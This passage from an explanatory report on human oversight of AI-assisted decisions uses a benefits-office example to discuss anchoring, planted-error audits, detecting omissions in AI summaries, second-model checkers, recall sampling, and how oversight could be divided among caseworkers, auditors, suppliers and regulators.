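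Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output doesn't fully protect reviewers from its influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, and it influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. Averaging is less useful for a benefits claim, which the caseworker must either award or refuse.

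A first answer also shows how sure the reviewer is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the odds that people switched to the AI's answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. But that analysis covered only 27 people and wasn't planned in advance.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. People guessed the answers to quiz-like questions before seeing answers from AI teammates. They got a little over a third right alone and 81.7% right with the AIs, while the best AI on the team got about three-quarters right. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of result synergy. However, people could also compare answers from two AIs, so guessing first may not explain much of the improvement.

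Keeping the two opinions separate helps most if the office then focuses on the claims where they disagree. Suppose the AI system and the caseworkers are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 180 claims and make the same mistake on only 10. If second caseworkers settled the disagreements and got 90% of them right, 28 wrong decisions would remain. At half an hour for each decision, this would take 590 hours, compared with 100 for the routing example. In practice, more wrong decisions would probably remain, because the AI system and the caseworkers may well make mistakes on the same claims.

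A Swedish screening study used a similar arrangement, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had been concerned. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

The main drawback for the office is that a caseworker who first decides from the full file saves no time by having the summary. The office could limit this method to risky claims, or use it on a few random claims each week. It would also learn from the random claims how accurate its caseworkers are without AI, and whether a caseworker and the AI together do better than either alone.

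### Showing the AI's reasons and doubts

Displaying a confidence score takes almost no extra work once the system produces one. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which a confidence score helped people judge when to trust the model. But the score's usefulness depends on its calibration. If the page about the warehouse worker shows 97% confidence because the system overlooked the doctor's letter, the score gives the caseworker another reason not to open the file.

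Explanations have a mixed record. *First Impressions* also cites a study on predicting diabetes in which people relied less on wrong advice and became more accurate when they received explanations along with prompts to reflect on them. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation. Those who also received AI-written analysis of the case, chosen to suit the situation, nearly always had the lowest rates of both accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones.

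Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can themselves be wrong, that people rarely study them closely, and that an explanation can anchor the reviewer's judgment. They suggest asking the reviewer questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" When reviewing a proposed refusal, the caseworker might answer that medical advice to leave would change her mind, and then look for it. Someone would have to write good questions and keep changing them, or she would soon answer from habit.

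### Planting known errors

An office can estimate how many errors its caseworkers miss by planting errors in some of the claims they review. Ordinary records don't show this. For example, the office could take closed claims whose right outcome is well established, change the recommendation or a fact in the summary, and mix them in with the day's work. The share that caseworkers correct is an estimate of the catch rate. The office could also mix in known claims with correct recommendations to estimate the false-override rate.

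A team of ten caseworkers who each get one planted error a day would see 50 in a week. If they caught 30, the office could estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Measuring one caseworker's catch rate that precisely would take ten weeks. If each caseworker reviews 14 claims a day, one planted claim takes up about 7% of their time.

The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that if the office planted only typing mistakes, it might measure a catch rate of around 80% while caseworkers missed two-thirds of the errors in applying the rules. The office could model the planted errors on those it finds in random audits.

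Planting errors also makes caseworkers see errors more often, which might keep them alert. If a caseworker meets a real error once every three or four days, one planted error a day makes errors more than four times as common. If that keeps her more alert, the measured catch rate will be higher than in an office that doesn't plant errors.

Mitchell and colleagues, who call planted errors "canaries", suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also propose tracking whether reviewers spend less time per case while approving just as many, or stop asking for further information. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff. Caseworkers who fear this might overturn anything that looks odd to avoid missing a planted error, so the office should also measure false overrides. It must also keep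 the altered claims separate from live ones, so that no real claimant gets a letter based on a planted error.

### Limits on workload, and work without AI

Most of these methods fail if the caseworker doesn't have time for them. The pathology experiment supports a limit on workload, since experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and avoiding targets that reward reviewers for approving more. They base these proposals on research in related fields and haven't tested them together, so nobody knows how many more errors an office would catch by adopting them.

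They also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. Suppose a caseworker works without AI one day in ten, and each claim takes her twice as long on those days. She would decide 5% fewer claims overall, but she would stay in practice at deciding from the file.

Routing makes workload more important because it takes away the easy claims. In the earlier example, the recommendations are wrong for 60 of the 200 claims sent to caseworkers. Someone who reviews 14 of these a day would see about four wrong recommendations, instead of one or two in a random mix. Frequent errors may keep her alert, but a whole day of difficult claims is also more tiring. If the office adds claims picked for random audit to her pile, without saying which they are, she gets some easier ones and stays familiar with ordinary claims.

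## How can a reviewer find what the AI left out?

When the summary of the warehouse worker's file leaves out the doctor's letter, nothing in the summary shows that it's missing, so the caseworker has to read the whole file to be sure the summary is complete. If checking the summary's statements takes five minutes and reading the forty-page file takes half an hour, looking for omissions uses up most of the time the summary was supposed to save. Doctors may face a similar problem. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations with patients, which found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could in some cases add editing work.

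Omissions therefore take longer to look for, but people don't necessarily miss them more often. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors edited AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the false statements and about the same share of the omissions. The shares may be similar because the doctors didn't have the source documents beside them and had to rely on memory and judgement for both kinds of error.

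Reviewers can miss many omissions even when they have the source. In a small study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, clinicians who had the source beside the summary found only 50.4% of the omissions.

### How often AI notes leave things out

Some of the best evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched each note for errors twelve times. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each error it considered important, and a third model settled disagreements. After this check, 31.3% of the notes had at least one surviving error, and 15.4% had at least one surviving omission.

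Some of the omissions would matter to a benefits office. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to stay off work until the problem was sorted out, but the scribe left this out of the plan. One product often left out the diagnosis the doctor had given aloud, so its notes contained advice with no reason for it.

The rates depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again and told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians who checked samples without knowing the panel's verdicts agreed with nearly all the errors it had confirmed. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be real, which suggests that the first, stricter count is too low.

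Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The strict review probably explains much of the difference. The models accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can tell whether the scribe invented something by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The models also didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere else in the note.

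A study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, measured errors by the sentence. In it, 50 doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes had no support in the transcript, and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript's sentences. If unsupported sentences occur independently, a note of 30 sentences has about a 36% chance of containing at least one. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes and found accidental omissions in 18% of them. That is close to the 15.4% above, although the two studies judged omissions very differently.

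Longer records may be harder. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both now very old, on 100 emergency visits. Bedi and colleagues report its rates as 47% for omissions and 42% for summaries with at least one invented statement.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

In April 2025, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a doctor and one by AI, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness but higher for conciseness, and these differences cancelled out in the total. Both of a summary's reviewers trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor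 wrote it and 85.3% when AI did.

Two measures distinguish these problems. Precision is the share of the AI's output that belongs there, and recall is the share of what belongs there that the AI included. If 20 facts in a file matter to the claim and the summary contains 15 of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. A supplier that advertises that 98% of the statements in its summaries are correct has told the office nothing about recall.

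Average recall can be misleading too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that an AI checker found 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes from which the researchers had removed something. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average, even if that fact is a drug allergy, so an office should also count how many summaries lack at least one fact that could change the decision.

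### Giving the reviewer something to look for

The office could set a list of required items before the AI system reads any files. For someone who left a job, the list might include the date, the reason given, the employer's account and any medical evidence. The system would have to fill in each item with a page number or "none found". If it misses the doctor's letter, the summary will wrongly list medical evidence as "none found", which the caseworker can check by flicking through the file for a letterhead. The list won't help with a kind of evidence that nobody thought to put on it.

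Links from each statement to its source make false statements quicker to find. They don't help the caseworker find the letter, because the summary doesn't mention it. But the office can use the same links to show her which pages the summary never cites. If page 31 is one of six uncited pages, she can look through all six in a few minutes.

The tool that Bedi and colleagues built does this sentence by sentence. An AI model scores each sentence in the source for how important it is and how likely the summary is to have left it out, and the tool highlights sentences that score high enough on both. The researchers set the two thresholds together, using documents with known omissions, so that the tool should miss no more than 15% of a document's omissions on average. In 75 reviews by three clinicians, the clinician, the tool or both caught 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians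 working without the tool, and reviews took no longer. But clinicians using the tool detected only 60.3% themselves, so they evidently didn't act on everything it marked.

It also highlighted a lot of text. For radiology reports and consultation transcripts, it marked between a quarter and a third of the sentences. For longer documents, such as the records behind a discharge summary, it marked 62% to 72%. At that rate, a caseworker with a forty-page file would still have to read the equivalent of at least 25 pages.

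Another method is to extract the facts from the file a second time and show the caseworker where the two versions differ. The second extraction has to work from the file without seeing the first summary, or it may repeat the same gaps. Comparing the two also gives an estimate of how many facts both missed. Suppose that over a batch of files the first extraction lists 90 important facts, the second lists 80, and 72 appear in both. The first found 72 of the second's 80, or 90%, so its 90 facts are probably about 90% of the total. That puts the total at about 100. Together they list 98, so about two are missing from both. If both tend to miss the same things, such as handwritten letters, the number missing from both is higher than this estimate.

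AI systems can extract facts well from clean text. In one test by Fox and colleagues, a model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for scripted consultations. It would probably do worse on a file of scanned letters. Also, many differences between two lists of facts don't matter. A simple checker that listed about 62 facts per consultation and looked for each one in the note flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no sensible note includes every fact.

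The office could also show the claimant the list of evidence and ask whether anything is missing. The warehouse worker knows he sent in a doctor's letter, so he could quickly see if it wasn't there. The office has to ask before the decision, while the caseworker can still use his answer. Asking would delay some claims, and some people wouldn't reply. The worker may also not know that medical advice counts as good cause, so the office should ask him directly whether a doctor told him to leave. It can't rely on him to point out missing evidence that would count against him.

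### Sampling what the AI discarded

Lawyers have a way to estimate how much a search has missed. In a lawsuit, one side may have to find every relevant document among thousands of emails and files, and software helps to sort them. Suppose an AI system keeps 2,000 of 10,000 documents, and lawyers who read those 2,000 find that 1,800 are relevant. They don't have time to read the 8,000 it discarded, so they read a random 400 and find 4 relevant ones. That is 1% of the sample, so they estimate that the system missed about 80 relevant documents, or 1% of the 8,000.

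| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Discarded (estimated) | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |

Recall is therefore about 1,800 / 1,880, or 96%. Precision is 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%.

The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. The system sorted about 97% of the documents correctly. A much worse system that kept 940 relevant documents and nothing else would have missed half of the relevant ones but still sorted about 91% of all documents correctly, because most documents are irrelevant and easy to discard.

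The estimate of 80 is uncertain because it depends on four documents. The 95% confidence interval for 4 in 400 is about 0.27% to 2.5%, or about 22 to 203 missed documents. Recall is then between 1,800 / 2,003 and 1,800 / 1,822, or roughly 90% to 99%.

A smaller sample could easily miss the relevant documents that the AI discarded. If 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, a sample of 40 has about a 67% chance of containing none. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that such a result gives a misleading impression of perfect recall.

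"Elusion" is lawyers' term for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the field, because a sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the paper's example, finding 24 relevant documents in a sample of 2,399 would narrow the estimate of recall to about 94% to 97%, but lawyers would have to read six times as many documents.

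But a sample that estimates elusion precisely may not estimate recall precisely. Suppose the system had kept only 180 relevant documents, and the sample of 400 discards again contained 4. Elusion would still be 1%, but recall would be 180 / 260, or about 69%, with an interval from about 47% to 89%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that people in the business grossly exaggerate how accurately samples can measure recall.

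The same work criticises firms that test only the software. Recall should be measured across the whole search, including documents that someone removed by keyword before the software processed them and relevant ones that a human reviewer rejected. In the benefits office, a letter that the mailroom never scanned is also an omission, but a reviewer can't find it by sampling the pages the AI system discarded.

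To use this method, the office could take 400 random pages that last month's summaries didn't cite and have an experienced caseworker read them alongside the claims they belong to. Suppose four contain something that the summary should have included. That is one page in a hundred, and if such pages are spread evenly, a file with 30 uncited pages has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. The sample shows roughly how common omissions are, but it doesn't correct them for most claimants, because only the sampled files get a second look.

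### When a second AI model does the checking

A second model can read the file and the summary and flag problems in seconds. Fox and colleagues, who work at a company that evaluates AI output, tested how well this finds omissions in medical notes. They made pairs of notes that differed in one fact. One note lacked the fact in 293 pairs and had something added or altered in 202. They counted how often a model scored the flawed note lower than the sound one, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the check, the figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

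Chen, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models detected planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A reviewer can question a listed item, but to notice a missing one it has to work out what the full list should be.

Models do better if they work out that list first. In one method that Fox and colleagues tested, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another grades how important each fact is, and the checker then looks for each one in the note. The method flags a note if any critical fact is missing, and names the fact. A cheaper method has a model list the facts and check them in a single answer. The table compares both methods with the best ordinary check, and with a version of the first method that also flags notes missing less important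 facts.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary check | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Flag any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Also flag missing supporting facts | 59.0% | 35.7% |

The last row finds the most omissions but raises many more false alarms. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 summaries leave something out, and a caseworker spends half an hour on each flagged file. Flagging only missing critical facts would send her about 49 files, which would take about 25 hours to check, and about half would have a real omission. Flagging missing supporting facts too would send her about 380 files, which would take 190 hours, and 59 would have a real omission. The right choice depends on how much a missed fact would harm the claimant. The two middle methods also did better on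 critical omissions alone, catching 39.7% and 58.9% of them.

These rates come from notes that each had one deliberate change. On 261 notes from the commercial scribes, the critical-fact method flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the earlier study had confirmed no error. An office would therefore have to set its own threshold using its own files.

Better models and more time to reason also help. Most of the ordinary checks used a GPT model that answered without reasoning first. Letting it reason raised one check's score on omissions from 57% to 67%, and a Gemini model did better than the GPT model on the same prompts. Both were still much better at finding added or altered content than omissions. The models tested are older than the best current models, which may miss less.

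A checker that works through a list of facts can miss false statements, because a summary can include every fact on the list and still say something false. The critical-fact method's underlying scores separated notes with added or altered content from sound ones only 66% of the time. An office that uses such a checker should also run an ordinary check for false statements.

A checker may also fail to flag a fact that appears only in the wrong place. When researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a restatement elsewhere in the note, the critical-fact method flagged none of 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. If a summary mentions the doctor's advice under "phone calls" but not under "reason for leaving", a checker may pass it, and a hurried caseworker may not connect the advice with the reason for leaving.

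Two models can also share a wrong idea of what matters. If neither has the rule that medical advice counts as good cause, both may treat the doctor's letter as background. Written instructions help. When two models graded the importance of medical details without instructions, they agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair with a written guide reached 0.66.

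Using models from different companies makes shared mistakes less likely, but it doesn't help if both receive the same incomplete file. If the scanner skipped the letter on page 31, both models work from the other 39 pages, and the office will learn about the letter only from the paper file or the claimant.

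## Who should check: users, specialists, developers or outside bodies?

Several people could discover the missing doctor's letter. The caseworker might read page 31, or an auditor might pick the claim for a sample. The supplier might notice that its system keeps skipping scanned letters. The claimant might mention the letter in an appeal, and a regulator might investigate if enough claimants complain. These people see different things and have different powers, so an office that relies on only one will miss errors that another would have found.

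### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no power, and neither does a right to object if the office ignores objections.
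- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise a risk and to see what would reduce it. She doesn't need to know everything about the system.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and then do it. Someone who is exhausted lacks this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

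On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A caseworker with five minutes to read forty pages would not be responsible for missing the letter, because she lacks epistemic access to it.

The AI Act covers the first two conditions fairly well but contains little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfair treatment. Her two duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. The caseworker has a similar problem if she has to close 14 claims a day. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though such work can't stop someone whose interests conflict with the role.

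A measure can also help with one condition while harming another. Having to explain her decisions may make the caseworker more attentive, but requiring a report only when she overrides the system may discourage her from doing so, as the investigations in Nevada's plan might.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. They also haven't tested whether people who meet the conditions catch more errors. The conditions still help in comparing candidates, because they show what each one lacks.

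### Checkers inside the office

Of the possible reviewers, only the caseworker sees every claim before the decision takes effect. She can change the result immediately, and she may have spoken to the claimant. But she is often hurried, and she usually sees the AI's recommendation before assessing the claim herself.

A specialist, such as an officer who knows the case law on good cause, is more likely to realise that a doctor's advice changes the result. Specialists are expensive, so Gaube and colleagues suggest that they might review only borderline cases. The office would also have to send them some confident refusals; otherwise they would never see the warehouse worker's claim.

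An organisation that relies on specialists to check AI outputs also has to keep training new ones. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that this is harder when AI does the work that used to give people practice. An office whose junior staff never decide claims by reading the files themselves may have nobody qualified to promote in ten years.

A second reviewer checks a claim again before the decision, while an auditor checks a sample of claims afterwards. Both can work without a target for closed claims. The second reviewer can correct an error before it harms the claimant, but she adds little if she reads the same summary as the first reviewer and makes the same mistake. The auditor comes too late for most claimants, but she can measure what share of errors reviewers catch and identify the ones they keep missing, which is useful only if somebody has to act on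 her findings.

### Suppliers, claimants and regulators

The supplier can fix the cause of an error instead of correcting it claim by claim, and it may see results from several offices. However, it doesn't know which recommendations were wrong unless those offices send it their corrections and appeal results. It also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for faults, since it could lose the contract over a serious one.

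The claimant may know facts that nobody else does and has the strongest reason to get a wrongful refusal reversed. But he can't change the decision himself, and he has little reason to challenge a wrongful award.

In the UK, he may be able to challenge the system as well as the decision about him. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that people can object when a public authority processes their data for a public-interest task. The authority must then stop that processing unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds" for continuing or needs the data for legal claims. It therefore has to review at least the purpose and nature of its decision-making, even if it doesn't reconsider the individual decision. This right applies even when a caseworker was meaningfully involved.

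A regulator has the most power over the organisation, as Uber's fine shows, but it can't read forty pages for every claimant. It depends on complaints, inspections and offices' records. It may also take years to act.

### Who can see a pattern?

Suppose the AI system wrongly recommends refusal for 8% of claimants whose first language isn't English and 4% of everyone else. A caseworker who decides 280 claims a month might have 28 from the first group. She would see about two wrong recommendations among those 28 and about ten among the other 252. Even if she recognised all twelve, she couldn't tell from so few whether the system treated the groups differently.

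An analyst who had 20,000 claims and the correct decision for each would find about 160 wrong refusals among the 2,000 claimants in the first group (8%) and 720 among the other 18,000 (4%), which is a clear difference. But the analyst couldn't learn from those totals that one man's doctor had told him to stop lifting.

The table scores each possible checker on the benefits example. The scores are rough judgements, and several could be different in an office that gave people more time or authority.

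| Overseer | Power | Knowledge | Self-control | Intentions | Best at finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | High for her claims | Medium: has the file but little time | Low if hurried | Mixed: must also close claims | Single errors |
| Specialist | High for claims sent to her | High | Medium to high | Good | Difficult single errors |
| Auditor | Medium: others must act | High for the sample | High | Good if independent | Patterns in one office |
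| Supplier | High over the system | Low without the offices' results | High | Mixed: must protect its sales | Technical patterns across offices |
| Claimant | Low: must ask others | High on his own facts, low on the system | Varies with health and stress | Strong, but only against refusals | Single errors |
| Regulator | High but slow | Low on single claims | High | Good if independent | Patterns across organisations |

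The specialist is the best reviewer of any single claim, but the office can't send her all of them. A sensible division of the work would give caseworkers enough time to check ordinary claims and send those with medical evidence to specialists. An auditor would sample the rest, including claims that nobody had questioned.

When oversight is divided, each overseer may leave the job to another, as in the hiring example. If three caseworkers notice missing letters but nobody tells the supplier, the fault remains. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor whether front-line staff and developers communicate.

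### Professionals who oversaw a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy guard against discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The experiment is one of the largest on the subject.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" system left out gender and nationality.

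The professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and those in banking earned whatever the borrower repaid. The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to see the fair system's grades and 477 to see the generic system's. They told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those using the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

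The warning did not measurably change how much people followed the AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one.

Their choices also earned them less than the AI's recommendations would have.

| Job and AI system | Average result of the applicant they chose | Average result of the applicant the AI recommended |
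|---|---|---|
| Banking, no AI | 109 points repaid | – |
| Banking, fair AI | 107 | 115 |
| Banking, generic AI | 110 | 120 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59 sums completed | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 60 | 61 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 60 | 65 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random. The right-hand column probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers tested it only on the applicants they had trained it on.

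Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that with the generic system, this preference turned into discrimination against women. The full report's more cautious detailed analysis finds that discrimination against men decreased with either system and reversed mainly among male participants. Both report that the generic system increased discrimination against Italians.

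The fair system didn't remove participants' preferences. They were less likely to choose someone from the other country, and German participants remained biased against Italians even when the AI ignored nationality. But the fair system didn't help people discriminate more precisely, since their preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

This failure differs from the automation bias in the mammography experiment. The professionals mostly used their own judgment, but the generic system still influenced them enough to change who they chose. Relying on it only loosely probably reduced the effect of its bias without removing it.

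The experiment has a weakness as a test of oversight, because participants earned nothing for being fair. They also had a financial reason to follow the generic system despite the warning, since its recommendations performed better. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power and much of the knowledge they needed, but the payments gave them little reason to form fitting intentions. Professionals whose job was to prevent discrimination might have done better, but many real managers are also rewarded for results. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

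Asking professionals whether their oversight works would not have revealed the problem. Participants rated the two systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had explained the difference between them. Participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the others.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Its experiment didn't test these measures, but it shows why individual judgement isn't enough.

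The benefits office could compare refusal rates before and after its caseworkers' check. Suppose the AI system recommends refusing 20% of claims from each of two similar groups, and the final rates are 18% and 23%. The caseworkers have introduced a gap that an audit of the AI system alone would miss, and the office should look at the claims they changed.

Even then, somebody has to decide whether a gap is unfair. An overseer can compare a system's accuracy with the figures its supplier promised, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that she isn't bound by the supplier's statistical measure of fairness. She has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Two competent overseers could therefore disagree about whether the same figures show unfairness.

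### Who checks the checkers?

If caseworkers and professionals are unreliable, adding an auditor does not solve the problem, because the auditor may be unreliable too. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing the whole system of oversight on the assumption that any overseer may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, separates overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers, such as caseworkers, can change a decision before it is final, while second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. He bases his proposal on the work of the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions don't depend on trusting whoever holds office. For example, elections remove bad leaders,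 and independent courts can overrule them.

Laux condenses Sztompka's principles of democracy into six for AI oversight. In the benefits office, they might look like this:

- **Justification.** The office publishes its reasons for using the AI system and evidence that its caseworkers catch errors.
- **Periodic mandates.** It changes auditors every few years, so that they don't go easy on a supplier to win repeat work.
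- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide the hardest cases, so that one careless or dishonest person can't settle them.
- **Limited powers.** No single body controls all the oversight, and bodies with similar technical skill can check each other.
- **Accountability.** Claimants can appeal, and overseers might be liable for negligence.
- **Transparency.** The office explains to the public, in terms they can understand, how its oversight works and how well it performs. It also says whether overseers use AI themselves.

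Laux's answer to who checks the checkers is that the auditor checks the caseworker, a rival auditor can check the first one's work, and claimants can challenge the result. This arrangement doesn't need a perfectly trustworthy body at the top. He gives the example of Meta, where human moderators review some posts that automated systems flag, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

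The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years takes her knowledge of the system with her, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum level of skill. Group decisions can be more accurate than individual ones. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. With two reviewers, neither can outvote the other, so Laux argues that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches should include a third person if it is meant to increase competence. In practice, though, reviewers share mistakes, and discussion can make a group more confident in a wrong answer.

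Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could improve their work. That seems doubtful if suppliers choose and pay their own auditors, since auditors may then win business most easily by finding few faults. Laux recognises this danger and so wants auditors to be rotated, but having a public body appoint them might address it more directly.

He expects his six principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. Nobody has tested the principles together. They would be easier to apply to safety, where people agree that deaths and injuries are bad, than to fairness. The justification principle at least requires offices to look for evidence. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports an experiment on how education experts correct wrong marks. It quotes a researcher who said that whether oversight works "tends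 to get assumed instead of being tested".

### Whom the public would choose

In the late 2024 survey described earlier, 58% of British respondents thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely, according to NatCen. People aged 55 and over favoured government or independent regulators, while those aged 18 to 44 leaned towards oversight by companies. NatCen's summary gives no percentages by age, so this may mean only that younger people chose companies more often than older people did.

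The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that over 75% of respondents wanted government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety, and 88% said it was important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

In later polling by the institute, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. The difference from the earlier 58% probably doesn't reflect a jump in support, because someone can support having a regulator and still think another body should take the lead. In the same polling, 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, so many people would presumably want a regulator to be independent of ministers as well as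 companies.

People don't seem keen to leave decisions about using AI to technical specialists either. TechRound also reports a survey for the innovation charity Nesta in which only 20% wanted to do so for public services.

These surveys were about AI in general, and a regulator would rarely look at an individual claim. Someone who wants a regulator may also want a caseworker to read their file and a tribunal to hear their appeal. The public's choice of a regulator makes sense for finding patterns and stopping dangerous systems, but it doesn't settle who should check individual claims.

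Companies that sell AI leave much of the checking to their customers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have long carried a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Under the AI Act, too, the supplier makes oversight possible and the user carries it out. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, calls this division of responsibility asymmetric.

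There is a reasonable case for having users check AI outputs, because the office has the file, knows its own rules and can phone the claimant, while the supplier may be in another country. But the user also has the least time and the least power over the system, and most employees who use AI at work admit that they don't check its results. Laux argues that developers should take on some oversight duties when a system keeps changing after it goes into use, because users may otherwise be unable to oversee it effectively.

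The office can share the work of checking more evenly without waiting for a regulator. Its contract could require the supplier to test the system on the office's own files, report how often the summaries omit important facts, and warn every customer when one of them finds a fault. If another office had already found that the system skips scanned letters, the caseworker would then know to check the file for them.

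## Should members of the public take part in oversight, and how?

Members of the public can help decide whether an office should use an AI system, which of its errors matter most and what its auditors should look for. They are poorly placed to check individual outputs. Organisations that have involved the public have mostly asked for advice and kept the decision for themselves.

### From information to a veto

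*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) describes two scales that rank participation by how much power it gives people. The older one is Sherry Arnstein's eight-rung ladder, designed for public planning. It runs from "manipulation" at the bottom to "citizen control" at the top, and Arnstein dismissed the methods near the bottom as tokenistic. The newer scale covers decisions about data and has five levels: informing, consulting, involving, collaborating and empowering. In the benefits office, a similar range might look like this.

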